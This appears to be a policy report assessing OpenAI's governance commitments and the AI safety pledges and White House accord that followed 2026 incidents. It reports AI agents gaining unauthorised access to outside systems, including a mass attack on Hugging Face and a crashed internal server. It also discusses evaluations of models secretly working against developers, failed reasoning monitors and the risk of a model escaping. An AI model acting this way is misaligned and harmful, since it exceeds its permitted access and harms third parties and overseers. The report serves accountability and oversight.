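The best evidence is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Kolter said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". The committee had also caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

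This is meaningful evidence, because Kolter was testifying in court and a delayed release costs the company money. But the committee has had its present authority since September 2024, and it is unclear whether either delay came after the agreement. The public also doesn't know which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or what OpenAI fixed. Those details matter because a month spent repairing a dangerous flaw would be much stronger evidence than a two-day wait for a missing test result.

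The testimony does count against the broadest criticism of structures like OpenAI's. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) compares the legal structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and argues that all three ultimately resolve conflicts between mission and money in favour of money. If the committee twice delayed a profitable model for safety reasons, OpenAI's structure has made at least some difference, though it might still fail when a delay would cost far more.

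OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. It has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. The committee can't require safeguards against a problem it doesn't know about, so knowing whether it was told would reveal more about its effectiveness than the number of delays.

### How much can outsiders confirm?

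The most detailed public assessment is Not For Private Gain's, from September 2026. Its authors work for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and for Encode AI, two advocacy groups. The campaign had opposed OpenAI's original plan, so its judgements are not neutral, but it credits the company where it finds evidence of compliance. It rated 20 promises:

| Rating | Promises | Examples |
|---|---|---|
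| Compliant | 5 | Headquarters in California, the committee's power to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Regular meetings with the attorney general, annual training for directors |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission on safety, resources for the nonprofit, independent directors |
| Uncertain | 1 | Board committees made up only of independent directors |
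| To be determined | 2 | Second nonprofit-only director, annual report |

Christiano's appointment has since settled one of the last two. The eight "presumed" ratings deserve little weight, because in most of these cases the campaign found no sign of a breach. For example, OpenAI's executives should have been available for about four quarterly meetings by October 2026, but nothing about the timing or content of any meeting is public. The attorneys general must know whether the meetings took place.

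*OpenAI Report Card* is harsher, accusing OpenAI of dropping safety from its mission during the restructuring. Not For Private Gain found no public change to the mission since then. The memorandum protects the mission as written in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so OpenAI could reword its mission statement elsewhere without breaking that promise. Such a change may still reflect the company's priorities, but it is weak evidence of a breach.

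### Is the committee independent and well enough staffed?

The safety committee consists of part-time directors who oversee a company with thousands of employees. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has dedicated staff. The nonprofit announced its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mainly for grants and general operations, and by September it still had no chief executive.

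Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk case that the business is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", which is not the division of work critics had hoped for. He had been asked about staff for safety research. The nonprofit doesn't need to do that research itself, but it does need people who can question the business's research, and nothing in his answer indicates that it has them.

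Lack of staff does not by itself prove that the business broke its promise. Under the memorandum, the business must provide what the nonprofit reasonably requires, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement. If the board never asked for a team to support the committee, the business did not refuse one. The nonprofit could also pay for a team itself, since its stake in the business is worth close to $200 billion. The nonprofit's directors, most of whom also sit on the business's board, are therefore mainly responsible for any shortage.

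Several of those directors have other commercial ties to OpenAI. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots using OpenAI's models, and Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run financial companies that buy from OpenAI. Altman is the only director who works for the company, so the business's board easily has an independent majority under a narrow definition of independence. The memorandum also excludes directors with any interest that "could compromise their judgment", but it lets the business's board decide who that covers. These ties don't show that a director would approve an unsafe model, but an outside body would be better placed to decide whether they compromise a director's judgment.

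The nonprofit has its own financial interest, because it will receive additional shares if the business's shares rise at least tenfold in value within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could encourage the committee to favour speed when caution would serve the public better. The rule on considering only the mission forbids this, but a breach would be hard for anyone not present to detect.

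Neither attorney general appears to have published an evaluation of the agreement's first year. Bonta said in 2025 that he would keep "a close eye" on OpenAI, and Jennings said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". OpenAI does not appear to have answered the two critical assessments point by point.

OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, which may put more pressure on the nonprofit's control. An ordinary share sale is not among the listed changes that require 21 days' notice. At their next quarterly meetings, the attorneys general could ask for written confirmation that the nonprofit's Class N powers and the safety committee's contract will remain in force after the sale.

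## Would the pledges made after the 2026 AI incidents satisfy a regulator?

The pledges would probably not satisfy a regulator as they stand, partly because none carries a penalty if broken. After AI agents got into outside computer systems without permission in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, and six companies signed a safety accord at the White House. Anthropic began giving evaluators access within about five weeks, while OpenAI took about nine weeks to announce a more restricted programme. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when its signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year.

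### The incidents and the promises

According to Not For Private Gain, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in a weekend-long attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, as AP's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* reported. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the hacking of an Australian government website among other incidents.

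On 18 August, OpenAI promised to adopt new safeguards and update its Preparedness Framework, and to slow its training in the meantime. It set no date for the update. The framework already called for a revision before any OpenAI model reached the "Critical" level of danger. OpenAI missed that earlier commitment, because by early September it had given GPT-6 Astra a Critical rating for cyberattacks without revising the framework, as Not For Private Gain points out.

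In September Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Ten days later OpenAI published the four areas it wanted outside assessors to test and seven principles for their work, including time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

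The White House accord followed on 29 September. President Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the one-page text, in which each company agrees to:

1. monitor its models during training and use, and ensure that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
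2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the same controls;
4. designate an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and make sure the company acts on them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no consequences for a breach, according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that no federal agency supervises compliance and that the companies need not publish their audits. The accord also does not specify who may act as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour, for example if one hired a firm that had helped to design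 the controls under review. Desai's company sells AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in stricter rules, but the accord does not rule out her example.

The first deadlines came on 3 December, when administration officials met the signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls by 31 December 2026. Each is to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

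### The five questions

The table applies the first four questions from the start of this report. It leaves out the fifth, what happens if a company breaks its promise, because none of the promises specifies a consequence. A state could still sue a company that misled the public about keeping its promise.

| Promise | Specific? | Dated? | Who checks? | What evidence? | Delivered by 3 December 2026 |
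|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: new safeguards and an updated Preparedness Framework | Barely, since it could meet the promise with small changes | No | Anyone, for the framework; OpenAI, for the safeguards | The new document | No update by early September; later progress unconfirmed |
| Anthropic: employee-like access for outside evaluators | Partly, since "employee-like" needs a definition | No | The evaluators | Their published findings | Access for one team had begun by 15 October |
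| OpenAI: the same access | Partly, for the same reason | No | The evaluators | Their published findings | Narrower pilot announced on 16 November |
| Accord: internal team and external auditor | Yes on hiring, no on the auditor's qualifications | 31 December 2026 | Nobody named | None required | Not yet due |
| Accord: minimum internal standards | No, since each company can write its own | 31 January 2027 | Nobody named | None required | Not yet due |
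| Accord: board committee reviews compliance | Yes, but one meeting would be enough | 31 January 2027, as an aim | The committee | None required | Not yet due |

OpenAI and Anthropic could probably meet the accord's deadline for an external auditor with evaluators they already have. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI presented its pilot as support for its commitments under the accord. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the company did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. A tracker should list the accord and Altman's pledge separately, because the pilot could satisfy the accord and still fall short of the pledge.

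### How much access did the evaluators get?

Anthropic gave six employees of METR, the research organisation that also tracks safety frameworks, company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public without revealing what they cover.

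These terms were negotiated. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

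In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it evaluates. That is a sensible minimum, but Anthropic still chooses its own evaluators, as OpenAI does.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will put six people inside the company for four months to investigate whether its models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to an audit.

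None of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and only two seem to have permission to talk to employees, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but this point comes from Apollo's own announcement.

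OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It has also given the assessors far more time than it gave the three outside researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack. Those researchers spent six days on site, at most 18 working days in total, while six Apollo staff working full-time for four months would put in about 500 working days. The three researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers.

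The most troubling restriction is that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but some important facts about safety are known only to a few employees. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face attack. If an employee told Apollo something similar and no document confirmed it, OpenAI could keep the account out of the report by refusing to confirm it.

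Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, since an ordinary employee can read Slack and talk to colleagues without permission. OpenAI can reply that the pilot is only a first phase and that Altman never set a date. Without a date, nobody can say when failing to finish counts as breaking the pledge.

### An evaluator pledge that a regulator could close

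The table below illustrates how the pledge could be rewritten as a commitment with a clear end. No company or regulator has proposed this text. Some terms come from Anthropic's arrangement with METR, but the dates and amounts are invented.

| Term | Illustrative commitment |
|---|---|
| Number of evaluators | At least six full-time staff, from an organisation that the regulator approves and that holds no equity in the developer |
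| Access | The same systems as the developer's own risk assessment staff, including internal messages and incident records. The only exclusions are customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture |
| Interviews | Private conversations with any employee who agrees, without notice to the developer |
| Start date | All six have working accounts by 1 March 2027, and keep them for at least 12 months |
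| Right to publish | A public report by 1 September 2027, without the developer's approval. The developer has 30 days to fix security flaws and request redactions, and the regulator settles disputes |
| Verifier | A regulator's official, who checks access logs and questions the evaluators in private |
| Consequence | For each day of delay, a penalty of 5% of average daily turnover, and no release of a new frontier model until the evaluators have access |

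On 1 March the official could find out within an hour or two whether six people could log in. If only four could, the developer would have missed the deadline, even if it had good reasons. The regulator would keep the case open until the report was published, the 12 months had ended and the evaluators had confirmed that nobody had obstructed them. The daily penalty matches the EU's maximum for breaking a competition commitment.

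OpenAI's pilot would meet the requirement for the number of people, since Apollo alone is sending six, but not the requirements for messages, interviews and length of access. Anthropic's arrangement comes much closer, but it would still lack someone to verify compliance and a consequence for noncompliance, and Anthropic, not an official, decides what to redact.

Private interviews and access to messages do create a risk of leaks, which a developer could object is serious, but so does every new employee, and companies manage that risk with contracts and monitored computers. A better objection is that the regulator could close this commitment even if the evaluators found a grave problem and the developer ignored it. The regulator would need a second commitment, with its own deadline, for fixing what the evaluators found.

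### How far does regulators' practice carry over?

The first difficulty is that no regulator has made a formal finding about the incidents. California's lawsuit is undecided, and the federal inquiry has produced no public conclusion. When the FAA settled with Boeing, both sides knew which reports had been late and which parts were faulty. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI and its critics could choose which failures mattered. For example, OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitors for models' reasoning did not run on the tests that led to the attack. A regulator would probably have turned this into a commitment not to run such tests without a working monitor. That commitment would be much easier to check than the accord's general promise of "robust internal controls."

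Italy's DeepSeek case showed, though, that a full finding isn't essential. Here, a regulator could similarly publish a short statement of its concerns and ask for a response to each.

Standards are a harder problem because researchers have no agreed test for whether a model would work against its developers. An airline inspector, by contrast, can recognize a cracked fuselage. MercoPress reports that Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that the accord lets companies "define what counts as safety". Regulators can partly avoid this problem by relying on commitments about access, records and reporting, which officials can verify without settling the scientific questions. But keeping such commitments doesn't prove that a model is safe, and regulators should not claim that it does.

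Secrecy makes checking harder too. To judge a danger, an evaluator may need information that the developer considers crucial intellectual property. Older regulators handle this by reading confidential material themselves and publishing an edited version. A private evaluator can do the same only on terms the developer accepts. Government involvement doesn't guarantee openness either. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House met leading AI companies in August to clear up confusion about the regulation of frontier models, but kept its rulebook private. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a company follows those rules.

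The greatest difficulty is that models can be replaced before an assessment of them is finished. The Canadian investigation of ChatGPT outlasted both of the models it examined. OpenAI made three major releases between June and September 2026, so the model that is newest when Apollo's four-month assessment starts could easily be superseded before it ends. METR's assessment of misbehaviour covers a single training run, and its conclusions may reveal little about the next one. A commitment should therefore apply to a practice, such as monitoring every cybersecurity test, rather than to a named model. The FDA has an easier task because a medicine usually stays the same while its manufacturer completes the promised study.

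These difficulties weaken some parts of the comparison more than others. Regulators' practices of setting dates, naming a verifier and separating "reported" from "verified" carry over to frontier AI almost unchanged, because they don't depend on the technology, but their ability to judge whether a remedy works carries over much less well.

### The case for voluntary arrangements

The best argument for voluntary arrangements is speed. Anthropic had outside evaluators in place about five weeks after making its pledge, and legislatures rarely write and pass a law that quickly. Duball reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House, said technological advances had already "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier House report on AI.

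Developers and specialist evaluators also know more about these systems than most officials do, and nobody yet knows what good embedded evaluation looks like. Anthropic is trying three levels of access and OpenAI has given its four assessors different tasks, so a government could learn from both before setting the rules. If a government had copied OpenAI's first version into law, every developer might have gained the right to choose which staff an evaluator may interview.

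Trump made a different argument for self-policing, telling reporters that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". That difficulty is a good reason to employ specialists, and METR's staff are now doing roughly what he described.

### The case for binding rules

A company that makes a voluntary pledge decides afterwards how to interpret it. OpenAI went from employee-level access to pre-approved interviews and didn't have to explain the change to anyone. The companies that most need an evaluator may also be the least willing to let one in. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of unsafe decisions. In that race, a developer that delays a model to let evaluators finish may lose customers to one that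 doesn't, and a rule that applies to both removes that disadvantage.

The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but competitors that coordinate can break antitrust law. Plaintiffs have already sued developers over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If a regulator wrote the standards, companies could follow them without having to agree on them among themselves.

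Lawmakers have started to move toward audits and independent evaluation. Crowell & Moring reports that California passed laws in October creating a process to validate AI auditors, that Illinois requires safety audits, and that the FRONTIER Act before Congress would include independent evaluation. The accord's signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. A federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around 1 February 2027.

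The stronger case is for a law that sets a few minimum terms. It could require independent evaluators, protect their right to publish and let an official settle disputes, while leaving the evaluators to decide what to test. This would keep most of the flexibility that supporters of voluntary arrangements value and stop a developer from narrowing the access it had promised. The main risk is that legislators would define "independent" so loosely that the law would only give weak audits official approval.

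### When is a later deadline too dangerous?

A deferred deadline is reasonable if little harm can happen while the firm works on the fix. OpenAI could take three months to improve a help article without putting anyone in danger. But Southwest should have grounded its uninspected aircraft at once, because every flight could have put passengers at risk.

OpenAI's conduct before the Hugging Face attack resembles the Southwest case. On 27 June its staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July agents crashed an internal server, and on 7 July, after a repair, the company resumed its cybersecurity tests. The attack on Hugging Face came within a week. Not For Private Gain argues that these details make the attack look foreseeable and avoidable. This is easier to see in hindsight, but a regulator that knew about the suspicious activity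 and the server crash should not have accepted a promise of better monitoring by the autumn while the tests continued.

Risk adds up in the months before a deadline. Suppose a company's tests carry a 2% chance each month of a serious escape. Over the six months before a deadline, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.98^6, or about 11%. If temporary limits cut the monthly risk to 0.2%, the six-month risk falls to about 1.2%. Nobody knows the real percentages, and that uncertainty is itself a reason for caution when the possible harm is large and hard to reverse.

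A regulator could therefore accept the later deadline on condition that the company follows interim limits until then:

- it runs no high-risk test without a working monitor and a person who can stop it;
- it keeps test systems disconnected from the internet;
- it caps the number of agents in a test;
- it reports any escape to the regulator within 24 hours;
- it does not release the model or use it widely inside the company until an outsider has checked the new safeguards.

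Some of these measures are clearly practicable, because OpenAI announced isolated test environments, restricted network access and extra monitoring for Astra. It also slowed its training in August, but restarted its largest run on 28 August, ten days after promising a new framework and before publishing one. OpenAI may have had good evidence by then that the run was safe, but a regulator would have asked for that evidence before the restart.

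Interim limits can also backfire. Developers run cybersecurity tests to find out what their models can do, so a company that stops testing but keeps releasing models may leave the public in more danger than before. A limit on tests therefore needs a matching limit on release. The accord contains neither limit, so its signatories can continue to train and release models while they hire their auditors and write their minimum standards, which are not due until four months after they signed.
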